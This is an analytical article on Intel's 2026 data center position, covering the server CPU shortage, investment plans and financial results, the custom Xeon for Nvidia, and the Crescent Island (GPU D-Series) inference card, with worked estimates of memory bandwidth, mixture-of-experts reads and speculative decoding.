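Server processors were so scarce in 2026 that Intel could sell nearly everything it made, although a competitor with a head start of a year or more would normally take many of its customers. Tan and Zinsner said in January and again in April that revenue would have been much higher with more supply. In July, Tan called the shortage of advanced wafers, memory and substrates one of the worst in the industry's history.

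The shortage shows in the results of Intel's data center business, which includes AI products.

| Quarter | Revenue | Change from a year earlier |
|---|---|---|
| January to March 2026 | $5.1 billion | +22% |
| April to June 2026 | $6.3 billion | +59% |
| July to September 2026 | $7.3 billion | +78% |

The third-quarter growth was the strongest in 15 years, according to Xinhua, but the 78% increase did not necessarily come entirely from shipping more processors. Zinsner attributed part of the improvement earlier in the year to price increases and a larger share of expensive models. A shortage had also held back sales in the second half of 2025, so the growth is measured from a lower base. Custom chips for other companies contributed too, but they were still a small part of the total at the end of 2025, with sales at an annual rate of just over $1 billion.

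Some of the demand comes from AI agents, but Intel's revenue figures don't separate this demand from ordinary server replacement. The shortage affects customers unequally. In *Intel’s CEO Is ‘Disappointed’ It Couldn’t Meet ‘Strong’ CPU Demand*, Martin (2026) quotes an executive at an American builder of Intel servers who hadn't seen the shortages Intel described. The executive suspected that manufacturers such as Dell had secured enough CPUs for ordinary businesses, while the largest cloud companies were buying whatever they could get.

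In October, Tan named three obstacles to making more server processors. The first was the yield and production time of the Intel 3 process, which were improving but not fast enough for Tan. The second was an industry-wide shortage of the substrates that Intel needs for EMIB packaging. The third was an explosion at an Intel factory in Israel that killed two workers and shut the plant down.

These obstacles would affect Diamond Rapids to different degrees. Its cores use 18A-P, but its four base dies and two hubs depend on the Intel 3 family, so poor Intel 3 yields would delay the whole processor. The substrate problem may be less severe, because Diamond Rapids connects its dies with ordinary copper wiring instead of EMIB. It still needs a large and complex substrate, and many companies compete for those. The Israeli factory makes older 10-nanometer server processors and no part of Diamond Rapids.

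The accident shows how slowly supply recovers. 凤凰网's *英特尔盘后暴跌21%* (2026) explains that a wafer takes about three months to pass through a factory and that a power failure during that time often ruins it. The plant had been closed for about two weeks and was due to reopen within days, but Intel still expected to lose $300 million in revenue in the fourth quarter and possibly a similar amount in the first quarter of 2027.

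Even planned changes in production take months to reach customers. Intel began moving production from laptop to server chips in the third quarter of 2025, and Zinsner didn't expect the resulting processors to leave the factories until late March 2026. To have plenty of Diamond Rapids chips at the end of 2027, Intel will have to commit wafers to them around the middle of that year, possibly leaving fewer for other products.

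### Paying for more capacity

Intel raised its investment plans during 2026. In January, Zinsner expected capital spending to be flat or slightly below the $17.7 billion of 2025. The forecast was for flat spending in April and for more than $20 billion by July, with a significant further increase in 2027. Zinsner said Intel was ordering factory equipment, speeding up clean-room construction and securing substrates and memory.

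In August, the month of the Hot Chips talk, Intel raised $20 billion by selling new shares, according to Martin. That is about as much as it planned to invest in all of 2026. The sale reduced existing shareholders' stake in the company. Tan said in October that the money was going into manufacturing capacity. This spending is stronger evidence than any statement about agents that Intel believes demand will last, because factories without customers would be a very expensive mistake, but Intel could still be wrong.

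Intel can probably afford the plan as long as server sales hold up. Its data center business made an operating profit of $2.5 billion in the second quarter, or 40% of revenue. The whole company made a net profit of $3.32 billion in the third quarter, according to Xinhua, but lost $11.4 billion over the first nine months, according to Europa Press' *Intel se desploma hasta un 30% tras perder 11.441 millones de dólares* (2026). It must therefore have lost nearly $15 billion in the first half. Its operations brought in $8.1 billion in cash over the same six months, which suggests that accounting charges caused most of the loss.

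Despite the server figures, Intel's shares fell by about 16% in after-hours trading on 29 October (Martin, 2026, *Intel Hits 15-Year Data Center Growth Record*) and by as much as 30.3% the next day (Europa Press). Intel had forecast fourth-quarter revenue of $15 to $16 billion. Analysts had expected an average of $17 billion according to 凤凰网, or $15.61 billion according to Martin, but both report that the profit forecast was far below what the market expected.

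Intel's share price fell mainly because of its PC business. Expensive memory had raised the price of laptops, and Intel expected its PC sales to fall by 20% from one quarter to the next. The drop is therefore poor evidence of weak demand for server processors. A long PC slump could free some factory capacity for servers, though only where both use the same manufacturing process, and it would also leave Intel with less money for new equipment.

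The shortage may protect sales of Diamond Rapids. Intel expects server demand to keep growing into 2028. If the shortage lasts that long, customers who can't get enough of AMD's Venice processors will buy Intel's even if independent tests show them to be slower. If it ends sooner, price and performance will matter more, and AMD has already had time to establish itself in those customers' data centers.

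### The custom Xeon for Nvidia

Intel also hopes to sell processors through Nvidia, whose Vera competes with Diamond Rapids. In January, Tan said the two companies were working on a custom Xeon with NVLink, the fast connection that Nvidia uses between its GPUs. Nvidia's $5 billion investment in Intel had closed the previous quarter. Tan didn't give a launch date or say which Xeon generation the chip would be based on.

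NVLink on Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs carries 900 GB a second each way, about seven times as much as 16 lanes of PCIe 6.0. PCIe is fast enough to move KV caches between turns, but NVLink would help if a GPU constantly read data from the processor's memory, for example when a model and its caches don't fit in the GPU's own memory. The processor's memory would then become the limit, because even at 1.6 TB a second it provides only a fraction of the bandwidth a large Nvidia GPU gets from its own memory.

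Nvidia's Vera has this kind of connection to Nvidia's GPUs but can't run x86 programs directly. A custom Xeon would offer the connection to customers who depend on x86 programs. Nvidia already uses ordinary Xeons where PCIe is sufficient. In April, Zinsner announced that Nvidia had chosen Xeon 6 as the host processor for its eight-GPU DGX Rubin NVL8 server.

The arrangement gives Intel a route into AI servers that doesn't depend on its own GPUs. But Nvidia decides which of its systems use Xeon and which use Vera, and it has good reason to prefer its own chip wherever customers don't need x86. Intel has announced no order volumes for the custom processor, so any estimate of its value to the company is still a guess.

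## Crescent Island: the GPU and the cards built on it

With Crescent Island, Intel also hopes to sell the accelerator that runs the AI model itself. According to TechSpot's *Intel confirms Crescent Island GPU will pack 32 Xe3P cores* (2026), Intel left out the 3D and ray-tracing hardware of its consumer GPUs and used the space for arithmetic hardware. TweakTown reports that the architecture, Xe3P, was originally meant for Celestial, a line of gaming GPUs that Intel canceled.

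### From one core to the whole chip

The chip's basic unit is the Xe core, which contains eight vector engines and eight XMX matrix engines. Eight Xe cores form a slice, and the chip has four slices, according to Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026* (2026). That makes 32 Xe cores and 256 engines of each type.

When the chip runs a language model, the XMX engines do the large matrix multiplications and the vector engines do most of the rest, such as scaling results between layers. In their slides, Mohan and Jiang compare the chip with Battlemage, the GPU generation in Intel's current graphics cards.

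| | Crescent Island | Battlemage (20-core version) |
|---|---|---|
| Xe cores | 32 | 20 |
| Registers per core | 1 MB | 512 KB |
| L1 cache or local memory per core | 512 KB | 256 KB |
| Shared L2 cache | 32 MB | 18 MB |
| Stages in each XMX engine | 16 | 4 |
| FP64 multiply-adds per core and cycle | 64 | 8 |

The registers of all 32 cores add up to 32 MB, as much as the L2 cache. A GPU needs that many because it keeps the data of thousands of threads in them, so that it can switch to another thread whenever one has to wait for memory. If a program runs out of registers, it has to move data to slower storage and back, which slows it down. Software can use the 512 KB in each core as an ordinary cache or deliberately fill it with data that several threads need.

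All the cores share the L2 cache, which Mohan and Jiang call a "bandwidth filter" because once one core has fetched a block of weights from main memory, the others can read it from the cache. The chip also has four video decoders and four encoders for agents that work with images and video.

### How a systolic array multiplies

An XMX engine is a systolic array, a chain of simple circuits that work in step with the clock. Each circuit multiplies an input by a weight, adds the product to the sum from the previous circuit and passes the new sum to the next.

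Suppose four stages hold the weights 5, 6, 7 and 8, and the inputs for one token are 1, 2, 3 and 4. The result should be 1×5 + 2×6 + 3×7 + 4×8 = 70. A second token, with inputs 2, 0, 1 and 3, follows one cycle later and should give 41. The table shows the sum each stage passes on.

| Cycle | Weight 5 | Weight 6 | Weight 7 | Weight 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | | | |
| 2 | 10 | 17 | | |
| 3 | | 10 | 38 | |
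| 4 | | | 17 | **70** |
| 5 | | | | **41** |

Each result takes four cycles, but once the chain is full, a new one comes out every cycle. Each stage passes its sum directly to the next, so the chip doesn't have to store sums in registers and read them back after every addition. For number formats with few bits, that storing and reading can use more energy than the multiplication.

The sums in a real model are much longer. Many of those in Llama 3.3 70B have 8,192 products. A four-stage chain would need 2,048 passes to add them up, with a trip to the registers after each pass. A 16-stage chain would need 512 passes, so it would make a quarter as many trips. Intel's engines handle several products per stage, which lowers both numbers but doesn't change the ratio.

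A deep chain wastes capacity on short sums. A sum of 20 products exactly fills five passes of a four-stage chain, but it takes two passes of a 16-stage chain and leaves 12 of the 32 places empty. This hardly matters for language models, whose matrices usually have dimensions of a hundred or more, often in multiples of 16.

Comparing Crescent Island with Intel's Arc Pro B70 shows how much the deeper engines raise performance, because the B70 also has 32 Xe cores but only four stages per engine. Mujtaba (2026), in *Maxsun Intel Arc Pro B70 32G Graphics Card Hands On Impressions*, gives the B70's AI performance as 367 trillion operations a second. Crescent Island's peak of 1.3 petaflops in FP8 is 3.5 times that, which is what engines four times as deep would give at a clock speed about a tenth lower.

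The peak FP64 rate of 10.2 teraflops, given in ServerNews' *Анонсирован Intel GPU D270, оптимизированный для инференса агентного ИИ* (2026), confirms the clock speed. To reach that peak with 32 cores that each do 64 multiplications and 64 additions per cycle, the chip must run at about 2.5 GHz. At that speed, 1.3 petaflops comes to about 1,000 multiplications per XMX engine per cycle.

Memory can't supply new weights nearly this fast. The chip can do about 870 operations in the time it takes to read one byte, but an FP8 weight occupies one byte and needs only two operations per token. To keep the XMX engines fully busy, the chip has to apply each weight to roughly 430 tokens at once. A long prompt easily provides that many tokens, but decode would need a batch of about 430 users.

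### FP8, FP4 and shared scales

An FP8 number works like scientific notation in binary. In its most common form, one bit gives the sign, four give the exponent and three give the digits. The values it can represent are 0.125 apart between 1 and 2, and 2 apart between 16 and 32. The largest value is 448.

FP4 has two bits for the exponent and one for the digits, so it can represent only 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4, 6 and their negatives. Most weights in a language model are far smaller than 0.5, so plain FP4 would round nearly all of them to zero.

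The MX formats solve this by giving each block of 32 numbers a shared scale. The scale is a power of two, chosen so that dividing by it puts the block's largest number near the top of the FP4 range. If that number is 0.09, for example, the scale is 1/64, so the software multiplies each weight in the block by 64, rounds it to the nearest FP4 value and stores the result. The chip later multiplies the stored value by the scale to recover an approximation of the original weight.

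| Original weight | Multiplied by 64 | Stored in FP4 | Restored weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.011 | 0.704 | 0.5 | 0.0078 |
| −0.024 | −1.536 | −1.5 | −0.0234 |
| 0.052 | 3.328 | 3 | 0.0469 |
| 0.090 | 5.760 | 6 | 0.0938 |

The smallest weight is off by 29% and the others by 2 to 10%. Whether a model tolerates errors of this size depends on the model and how its developers prepared it. A single large weight can cause larger errors. If the block also contained a weight of 3, the scale would have to be 1/2, and all four weights in the table would become zero. Keeping blocks small limits this effect to the other 31 weights in the block.

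The scale takes up eight bits per block, or a quarter of a bit per number, so the 70 billion weights of Llama 3.3 occupy about 37 GB in MXFP4. Battlemage's XMX engines don't support FP8, FP4 or the MX formats, so software has to convert weights stored in them before multiplying. Crescent Island's engines support all of them. Intel's October announcement gives a peak only for FP8, so it is unclear whether FP4 also speeds up the arithmetic or only saves memory and bandwidth.

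Crescent Island also handles high-precision FP64 arithmetic at what Intel calls "full rate". Many AI chips have very little FP64 hardware, so the card has a second market in research centers and in banks, which use FP64 for some financial calculations.

### August's chip and October's cards

Intel released details of Crescent Island in stages. Intel (2025) first announced it in October 2025 with 160 GB of memory, as CRN's *Intel Reveals 160-GB, Energy-Efficient Inference GPU As Part Of New Yearly Cadence* reported. In June 2026 Intel raised the maximum to 480 GB but still gave no throughput figures, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel details long-awaited Crescent Island AI GPU at Computex* (2026). The Hot Chips announcement in August added the number of cores and engines, but not the memory bandwidth or arithmetic speed, the two figures that best indicate how fast a model will run.

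Both figures came on 12 October, when Intel renamed the product the GPU D-Series. Tom's Hardware's *Intel's Crescent Island AI accelerator officially powers new GPU D-Series products* describes the 1.3 petaflops as a theoretical peak. The first model is the D270, a two-slot card.

The bandwidth of 1.5 TB a second fits the memory bus. Killian (2026), in *Intel GPU D-Series Turns Crescent Island Into A 1.3 PFLOPS AI Beast*, reports a width of 1,280 bits. LPDDR5X commonly runs at 9,600 million transfers a second, which gives:

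1,280 bits × 9,600 million ÷ 8 = 1,536 GB a second

In June, TechSpot expected only 684 GB a second. It assumed slightly faster memory, so it must also have assumed a narrower, 512-bit bus.

| Version | Memory |
|---|---|
| Intel's own D270 card, air-cooled | 160 GB |
| Cards from other manufacturers | up to 480 GB |
| Liquid-cooled and dual-GPU versions | not clearly specified |

HardverFokusz.hu's *Bemutatkozott az Intel Crescent Island GPU-ja* (2026), a report from the SC26 conference in November, mentions the liquid-cooled and dual-GPU versions. It gives 480 GB for the hardware as a whole, without separating the versions.

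A manufacturer can reach 480 GB by using memory chips with three times the capacity on the same bus, which leaves bandwidth unchanged. Buyers therefore need to know which card a claim refers to. Intel says a single card supports models with up to 300 billion parameters. In FP8, a model of that size takes up 300 GB, which only a partner's card can hold. In MXFP4, it takes up 159 GB, so it would just fit on Intel's 160 GB card but leave almost no room for KV caches. Intel also says eight cards support a trillion parameters, which its own cards can do even in FP8 because together they have 1,280 GB.

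### LPDDR5X compared with HBM

HBM consists of stacks of memory dies in the same package as the GPU. It is faster than LPDDR5X mainly because it has more data wires. An HBM4 stack has 2,048, so Nvidia's Rubin GPU, with eight stacks, has 16,384. Nvidia gives Rubin's bandwidth as about 22 TB a second, nearly 15 times Crescent Island's, though each wire carries only about a tenth more data. So many connections require very fine silicon wiring inside the package, whereas LPDDR5X chips can sit on an ordinary circuit board.

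The largest Crescent Island cards have slightly more memory than AMD's MI450X, which Wccftech lists at up to 432 GB, and more than Rubin, which it lists at 288 GB. Intel's own 160 GB card has less than either.

LPDDR5X draws less power than HBM mainly because it moves less data. Both need a few picojoules to transfer a bit. Assuming 4 picojoules per bit for both, moving 1.5 TB a second takes 48 watts and moving 22 TB a second takes about 700 watts. LPDDR5X also uses very little power when idle, since its main market is battery-powered devices. But in a server that reads memory constantly, HBM may well be just as efficient per byte.

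LPDDR5X's price advantage over HBM is better supported, though neither Intel nor its suppliers have published prices. Micron has said that a gigabyte of HBM takes about three times as much wafer area as a gigabyte of ordinary DRAM, and stacking and packaging add further cost. Demand has made HBM scarce and expensive, and Techzine's *Intel expands AI portfolio with Crescent Island GPU* describes LPDDR5X as a practical way to cut costs and simplify production. But the shortage now affects all DRAM, and a 480 GB card uses as much memory as 30 laptops with 16 GB each.

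Smartphone memory also needs better error protection in a server. LPDDR5X has no extra chips for error-correcting code, so controllers often store the code in ordinary memory, which takes up capacity and bandwidth. Mohan and Jiang say their design avoids this loss by sending the code over wires that the standard provides for other purposes. The card can also stop using faulty areas of memory while it is running.

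### Against two other air-cooled cards

For a customer with ordinary servers, two Nvidia cards are closer rivals to Crescent Island than Rubin is, because Rubin needs liquid cooling and a special rack. Like Crescent Island, both cards plug into a PCIe slot and work with air cooling. The RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell Server Edition uses GDDR7, the memory used in gaming graphics cards, and the older H200 NVL uses HBM.

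| | Intel D270 | RTX PRO 6000 | H200 NVL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | 160 GB | 96 GB | 141 GB |
| Bandwidth | 1.5 TB/s | 1.6 TB/s | 4.8 TB/s |
| Peak in FP8 | 1.3 petaflops | about 1 petaflop | about 1.7 petaflops |
| Power limit | 350 W | 600 W | 600 W |
| FP8 teraflops per watt | 3.7 | 1.7 | 2.8 |
| Bandwidth per watt | 4.3 GB/s | 2.7 GB/s | 8.0 GB/s |
| 50,000-token caches beside Llama 3.3 70B in FP8 | 10 | 3 | 8 |

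The D270 is better than the RTX PRO 6000 in every row except bandwidth, which is nearly equal. The H200 NVL generates text for a single user about three times as fast as the D270 and has almost twice the bandwidth per watt. On paper, the D270 is more efficient for services that mostly process long inputs, and the H200 NVL is more efficient for those that mostly generate text. AMD also has a PCIe card, the Instinct MI350P.

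In April, Intel (2026) presented a system that uses GPUs for prefill, accelerators from the startup SambaNova for decode, and Xeon 6 processors to run the agents' tools. Intel therefore doesn't expect GPUs alone to be the best choice for customers who need fast output.

Intel's own test results for the D270 are consistent with its specifications. *Intel Benchmarks Show 350W GPU D270 Beating NVIDIA’s RTX PRO 6000* (Killian, 2026) reports that Intel compared the two cards at SC26 in November on four methods of pricing stock options. The D270 was 1.92 to 5.9 times as fast, and HardverFokusz.hu gives the average as 4.5. Killian attributes the lead to FP64 and to the larger memory. FP64 probably explains most of it, since Nvidia's card peaks at only about 2 teraflops in that format, a fifth of the D270's peak. Memory probably matters less because pricing options rarely needs even the 96 GB on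 Nvidia's card.

These results give little indication of how well the card would run agents. For AI, HardverFokusz.hu reports 29% lower latency and 12% higher throughput, without naming the model or the card Intel used for comparison. If that card was again the RTX PRO 6000 and both cards ran at their power limits, the D270 produced about 1.9 times as much text per watt. That efficiency would be useful in a data center short of electricity, but the lead in raw speed is small.

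### Linking cards over PCIe

A model too large for one card has to run on several. Crescent Island has no fast link like Nvidia's NVLink, so its cards exchange data through PCIe 5.0 switches at up to 64 GB a second each way, about a fourteenth of NVLink's speed on Blackwell GPUs.

How much this slows the system depends on how the operator divides the model. One method splits every layer among all the cards, which combine their partial results twice per layer. Llama 3.3 70B has 80 layers, and each combination involves 8,192 two-byte numbers per token. That comes to 2.6 MB per token, or 131 GB for the bug-fixing agent's 50,000 tokens. With the usual way of combining results among eight cards, each card sends about 230 GB, which takes 3.6 seconds over PCIe. The arithmetic takes only 0.7 seconds, so the cards would spend most of prefill waiting for each other.

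The other method gives each card ten complete layers. Each card passes on only 16 KB per token, or 0.8 GB for the whole input, which takes about 0.01 seconds. But each new token has to go through the eight cards in turn, so a single user gets text no faster than from one card. The cards have to work on different users' requests to keep all eight in use.

PCIe is thus a reasonable way to add memory and serve more users, but a poor way to speed up a single agent. Mohan and Jiang present it mainly as a way to add capacity. PCIe also keeps the system's cost down, since server makers already use PCIe switches and don't have to buy a proprietary link.

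### Software and the record with Gaudi

Most developers write for Nvidia's software platform, CUDA, so a new accelerator needs software that hides the difference. Crescent Island supports PyTorch, the most widely used framework for building models, and vLLM and SGLang, two open programs that run models for many users at once. TweakTown also lists llm-d and Nvidia's Dynamo, which distribute requests among several GPUs and can send an agent's next request to the GPU that still holds its KV cache. Operators who use these programs may only have to change some settings, unless they have written custom CUDA code, which they have to rewrite.

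Intel has been preparing the software on its Arc Pro graphics cards, which share the Xe architecture. According to ServerNews, code written for those cards runs on the D-Series without changes to its kernels, the small programs that do the calculations on the GPU. This lets developers start with a much cheaper card, though their code will probably still need some tuning to get the best speed from a 16-stage array. Intel also promises to support new models on the day they are released and names Meta's Muse Glimmer as an example.

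Intel acquired Gaudi, its previous line of AI accelerators, when it bought the Israeli company Habana Labs in 2019. Gaudi 3, released in 2024, has 128 GB of HBM, 3.7 TB/s of memory bandwidth and about 1.8 petaflops of FP8 compute, which makes it faster on paper than the D270. Yet Intel missed its 2024 target of $500 million in Gaudi sales, a tiny amount compared with Nvidia's sales. Pat Gelsinger, then chief executive, blamed the change from Gaudi 2 to Gaudi 3 and software that was hard to use.

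Gaudi has its own architecture and programming tools, so customers who adapted their code to it can't simply carry that work over to Crescent Island. Intel had planned to combine Gaudi and its GPUs in a chip called Falcon Shores, but decided in early 2025 not to sell it. StorageReview's *Intel Targets AI inference at OCP 2025 with Crescent Island GPU* (2025) reports that Intel was still promoting Gaudi in October 2025, presenting a design for a full rack alongside Crescent Island.

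Techzine reports that Intel now aims to release a new data center GPU every year. Customers have reason to wait and see whether it does. A shared architecture would at least protect some of their work if one product fails. The Arc cards also give Intel a reason to maintain the software even if few people buy the D-Series.

### Shipments, prices and tests by December 2026

By mid-October, Intel was sending engineering samples to server makers, cloud companies and software developers, according to ServerNews. TechSpot expects the official launch in 2027, so the "second half of 2026" date in many reports refers to samples.

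Intel appears not to have announced a price for its Crescent Island cards as of early December, so its promise of better economics can't be checked. The price of the Arc Pro B70 hints at how hard that promise may be to keep. The B70 has 32 GB of memory and started at $949 in June, but by August its price had risen by up to 48% in a month and was approaching $2,000, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel's Arc Pro B70 workstation GPU*. The D270 has five times as much memory as the B70, and a partner's card can have 15 times as much.

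There also seem to be no independent tests of the D270. Intel has published results for the Arc Pro B70 in MLPerf, an industry benchmark whose common rules let outsiders compare AI hardware. MLPerf results for the D270 running a large model on long inputs would be much more informative than the option prices.

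## Intel's case for memory capacity over bandwidth

Crescent Island cards hold up to 480 GB of memory but read it at only 1.5 TB a second, a fraction of what GPUs with HBM reach. Mohan and Jiang defend this choice by citing speculative decoding and the growing gap between the weights that models store and those they read per token. Both arguments have some truth, but how much depends on how many tokens the chip processes together.

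### How a mixture-of-experts model reads less

In a dense model such as Llama 2 70B, every token uses every weight. A mixture-of-experts model divides most of each layer into separate blocks of weights, called experts. A small router scores the experts for each token and sends the token only to those with the highest scores. The chip has to store all the experts, because the next token may go to any of them, but it reads only the chosen ones for each token.

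Kimi K2, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 384 experts per layer and uses 8 of them for each token. It has about 1,040 billion weights and uses 32 billion per token. Some of these are shared weights that every token needs, such as the ones that relate tokens to one another. If S is the number of shared weights and E the size of one expert, added up over all layers, then:

S + 384 × E = 1,040 billion

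S + 8 × E = 32 billion

Subtracting one line from the other gives 376 × E = 1,008 billion, so each expert has about 2.7 billion weights and the shared part has about 10.6 billion.

### Rebuilding Intel's two ratios

Mohan and Jiang compare Llama 2 70B, from 2023, with Kimi K2, from 2025. By their count, the memory a model occupies rose by a factor of 7.5, and the memory it reads per token fell by a factor of 4.4. Both figures match the published parameter counts if Llama 2 uses 16-bit weights and Kimi K2 uses 8-bit weights.

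| | Llama 2 70B | Kimi K2 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights stored | 70 billion | 1,040 billion | 14.9 times as many |
| Weights read per token | 70 billion | 32 billion | 2.2 times fewer |
| Bytes per weight | 2 | 1 | half |
| Memory occupied | 140 GB | 1,040 GB | 7.4 times as much |
| Memory read per token | 140 GB | 32 GB | 4.4 times less |

The switch from 16-bit to 8-bit weights is unrelated to the use of experts, but it changes both ratios by a factor of two. If an operator also ran Llama 2 70B in FP8, memory read would fall by a factor of only 2.2, and memory occupied would grow by a factor of 14.9. Intel's main point still holds, because in any format Kimi K2 stores about 33 times as much as it reads for one token, while Llama 2 reads everything it stores.

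The comparison also depends on the starting point. Llama 3.1 405B, a dense model on the same chart, occupies 810 GB in a 16-bit format. Kimi K2 needs only 1.3 times that capacity and reads 1/25 as much data per token. The chart also includes much smaller mixture-of-experts models, such as Qwen3-Next-80B, which takes up 80 GB in FP8. The largest open models need more capacity than before, but a buyer who is content with a smaller model doesn't need the extra memory.

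### Speed limits for a single user

According to Mohan and Jiang, every mixture-of-experts model on their chart reads between 3 and 78 GB per token. At 1.5 TB a second, this gives the following limits for one user:

| Model | Read per token | Tokens per second, at most |
|---|---|---|
| Lower end of Intel's range | 3 GB | 500 |
| Kimi K2, FP8 | 32 GB | 47 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, FP8 | 70 GB | 21 |
| Upper end of Intel's range | 78 GB | 19 |
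| Llama 2 70B, 16-bit | 140 GB | 11 |

The upper end matches Mixtral 8x22B, a model from 2024 that uses 39 billion weights of two bytes each per token.

Intel assumes in its chart that each user needs 30 tokens a second. Serving one Kimi K2 user at that speed takes 960 GB a second, nearly two thirds of the card's bandwidth. Users don't read most of what an agent writes while it works, so a speed faster than most people read can still keep them waiting. If Kimi K2 writes 3,000 tokens of reasoning before its next command, the wait is 100 seconds at Intel's assumed speed, 64 seconds at the card's limit, and 20 seconds with the 4.8 TB a second of Nvidia's H200 NVL.

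The audience at Hot Chips couldn't do this calculation because Intel hadn't given the bandwidth. TechRadar reported that Intel told the website Chips and Cheese it wouldn't disclose it. ServeTheHome's *Intel Crescent Island 160GB to 480GB LPDDR5X AI GPU at Hot Chips* (2026) guessed 650 to 700 GB a second, which would have limited Kimi K2 to about 22 tokens a second. In October, Intel gave a bandwidth more than twice as high, which made its argument considerably stronger.

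Mohan and Jiang leave out the KV cache, which the chip has to read along with the weights for every new token. This makes little difference for Kimi K2, which stores keys and values in compressed form. They take up about 35 KB per token at one byte per number, so a context of 50,000 tokens adds 1.8 GB to the 32 GB of weights. The smaller Qwen3-30B-A3B needs only about 3 GB of weights per token, but the same context adds 2.5 GB, which lowers its limit from 500 tokens a second to about 275. Intel's chart is meant for agentic use, where contexts tend to be long, so it overstates the speed limits of small models the most.

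### How many cards a trillion parameters need

In FP8, Kimi K2's weights alone require three 480 GB cards or seven 160 GB cards. The three larger cards have 400 GB left for KV caches, enough for about 225 agents with 50,000-token contexts, compared with 80 GB and about 45 agents on the seven smaller cards.

On a single card, the benefit of extra memory depends on the size of the model. Mohan and Jiang say that Crescent Island easily holds FP8 weights and KV caches that don't fit on a GPU with less memory, though HotHardware's *Intel Crescent Island GPU Flexes 32 Xe3P Cores, 480GB LPDDR5X* notes that this will depend on the model. ServeTheHome noticed that the slide compares 160 GB with 96 GB, the capacity of Nvidia's RTX PRO 6000. Ling-flash-2.0, with 103 billion parameters, would fit only on Intel's card. A model with 30 billion parameters would fit on both, and Qwen3-235B-A22B would fit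 on neither.

### What happens when users share the cards

The saving from experts shrinks when the chip serves several users together, because their tokens need different experts. If the router chose at random, a given expert would have a chance of 1 − 8/384 of not being among a token's eight. For n tokens, the expected number of different experts is therefore:

384 × (1 − (1 − 8/384)^n)

Eight tokens would use about 60 experts in each layer, and the chip would have to read all of them plus the shared weights. For a dense model, the chip reads the same weights however many tokens it processes, as the last column shows for Llama 3.3 70B in FP8.

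| Tokens processed together | Experts used in Kimi K2 | Read per pass | Read per token | Llama 3.3 70B, read per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 32 GB | 32 GB | 70 GB |
| 8 | 60 | 170 GB | 21 GB | 8.8 GB |
| 64 | 284 | 772 GB | 12 GB | 1.1 GB |
| 256 | 382 | 1,035 GB | 4.0 GB | 0.3 GB |

For a single user, Kimi K2 reads less than half as much as the dense model. With three users the two are about equal, and with 64 Kimi K2 reads 11 times as much. Even against Llama 2 70B with 16-bit weights, the baseline Intel chose, Kimi K2 loses its advantage at seven users. Real routers use some experts more often than others, so the true numbers are probably somewhat lower, but the trend is the same. Intel's claim that models need less bandwidth is true for one user at a time, but few operators can afford to run a trillion-parameter model that way.

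Larger cards make this problem worse. Three 480 GB cards have a combined bandwidth of 4.5 TB a second, so reading 772 GB takes 0.17 seconds, and each of the 64 users gets about 6 tokens a second. With seven 160 GB cards, the combined bandwidth is 10.5 TB a second and each user gets about 14 tokens a second. Even if the cards share the work evenly and lose no time exchanging data, as these estimates assume, both rates are well below Intel's 30 tokens a second.

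Capacity is most valuable for data that the chip has to keep but rarely reads, such as the KV caches of agents that are waiting for a tool. If each agent spends 30 of every 40 seconds waiting for tests, three quarters of the caches are idle at any moment, taking up space but no bandwidth. This is a better argument for large, slow memory than the one about experts, although a server can also move idle caches to the CPU's memory and bring them back in a fraction of a second.

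### Guessing ahead

In speculative decoding, the guesses usually come from a small draft model. Suppose an agent is writing a line of code that begins with "return", and the draft model proposes "a", "+", "c" and ";". In one pass, the large model computes its own token for each position. The first two match, but its third is "b" instead of "c". The software keeps "a" and "+", adds "b" and discards the rest. The pass has produced three tokens, the same three that the large model would have generated alone.

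Mohan and Jiang report that recent mixture-of-experts models produce 2.9 to 4.9 tokens per pass with eight-token drafts, compared with one in plain decoding. They add that doubling the draft length doubles the arithmetic but yields only 1.39 times as many tokens.

The return diminishes because one wrong guess spoils all the guesses after it. If each guess is right 79% of the time, a pass over n tokens produces on average:

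1 + 0.79 + 0.79² + … + 0.79^(n−1)

That is 2.9 tokens for n = 4 and 4.0 for n = 8, or 1.39 times as many.

The numbers of accepted tokens are published results for SpecBundle, a set of draft models introduced in LMSYS's *SpecBundle & SpecForge v0.2* (2025). LMSYS, the group behind the SGLang software, says most earlier draft models were trained on small datasets and often guessed poorly. Intel's slide omits the corresponding speeds. Accepting 4 tokens per pass makes the model less than four times as fast if checking eight tokens takes longer than generating one.

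Checking drafted tokens adds little time on a dense model, because the chip reads the same weights either way. On a mixture-of-experts model, drafted tokens can need different experts, just as tokens from additional users can, so the chip reads more weights. Under the random-routing estimate, a pass over eight tokens of Kimi K2 reads 170 GB instead of 32 GB, or 5.3 times as much. Drafting would then make the model slower, because each pass produces only 2.9 to 4.9 tokens.

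However, neighboring tokens share more experts than random routing would predict. In *The Limits of Speculation*, Amankulov and Mamatin (2026) recorded more than 900,000 passes of Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B, which uses 8 of 128 experts for each token. Passes over eight tokens typically used 26 experts per layer, half of the 52 expected from random routing. If Kimi K2 also needed only half the experts that random routing would use, a pass would read about 90 GB, 2.8 times as much as for one token. Intel's range of accepted tokens would then give a speedup of 1.0 to 1.7 times, before counting the draft model's time.

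Such a pass needs little arithmetic, although Mohan and Jiang discuss it under the heading "Decode Becomes a Compute Problem". Eight tokens of Kimi K2 need about 0.5 trillion operations, which the D270 can do in 0.4 milliseconds at its peak rate, while reading 90 GB of weights takes 60 milliseconds. The card would have to process about 14,000 tokens in one pass, or eight-token drafts for some 1,800 users, before the arithmetic took as long as reading all of Kimi K2's weights.

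### Measured speedups

Saxena, Tsai and colleagues (2025), in *Utility-Driven Speculative Decoding for Mixture-of-Experts*, found that drafting often slowed mixture-of-experts models down. They used a simple drafting method that looks for matching phrases in the earlier text. It made the dense Llama 3 8B 1.4 to 1.8 times as fast, and checking the drafts added at most 3% to each pass's time. On Mixtral, which uses 2 of 8 experts, checking took two to three times as long as generating one token. When Mixtral wrote code, each pass yielded 3.2 times as many tokens, but generation was only 1.4 times as fast. On mathematical problems, drafts of three tokens caused a 54% slowdown. Their remedy, which measures the benefit every few passes and switches drafting off when it doesn't raise speed, limited the slowdown to 5%.

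Better draft models have since improved the results. *Making Every Verified Token Count* (Pan, Tao and colleagues, 2026) is the closest test of Intel's claim because it used SpecBundle draft models for a single user. It compared fixed drafts of 32 tokens with its own method, which drops guesses that are unlikely to be worth checking.

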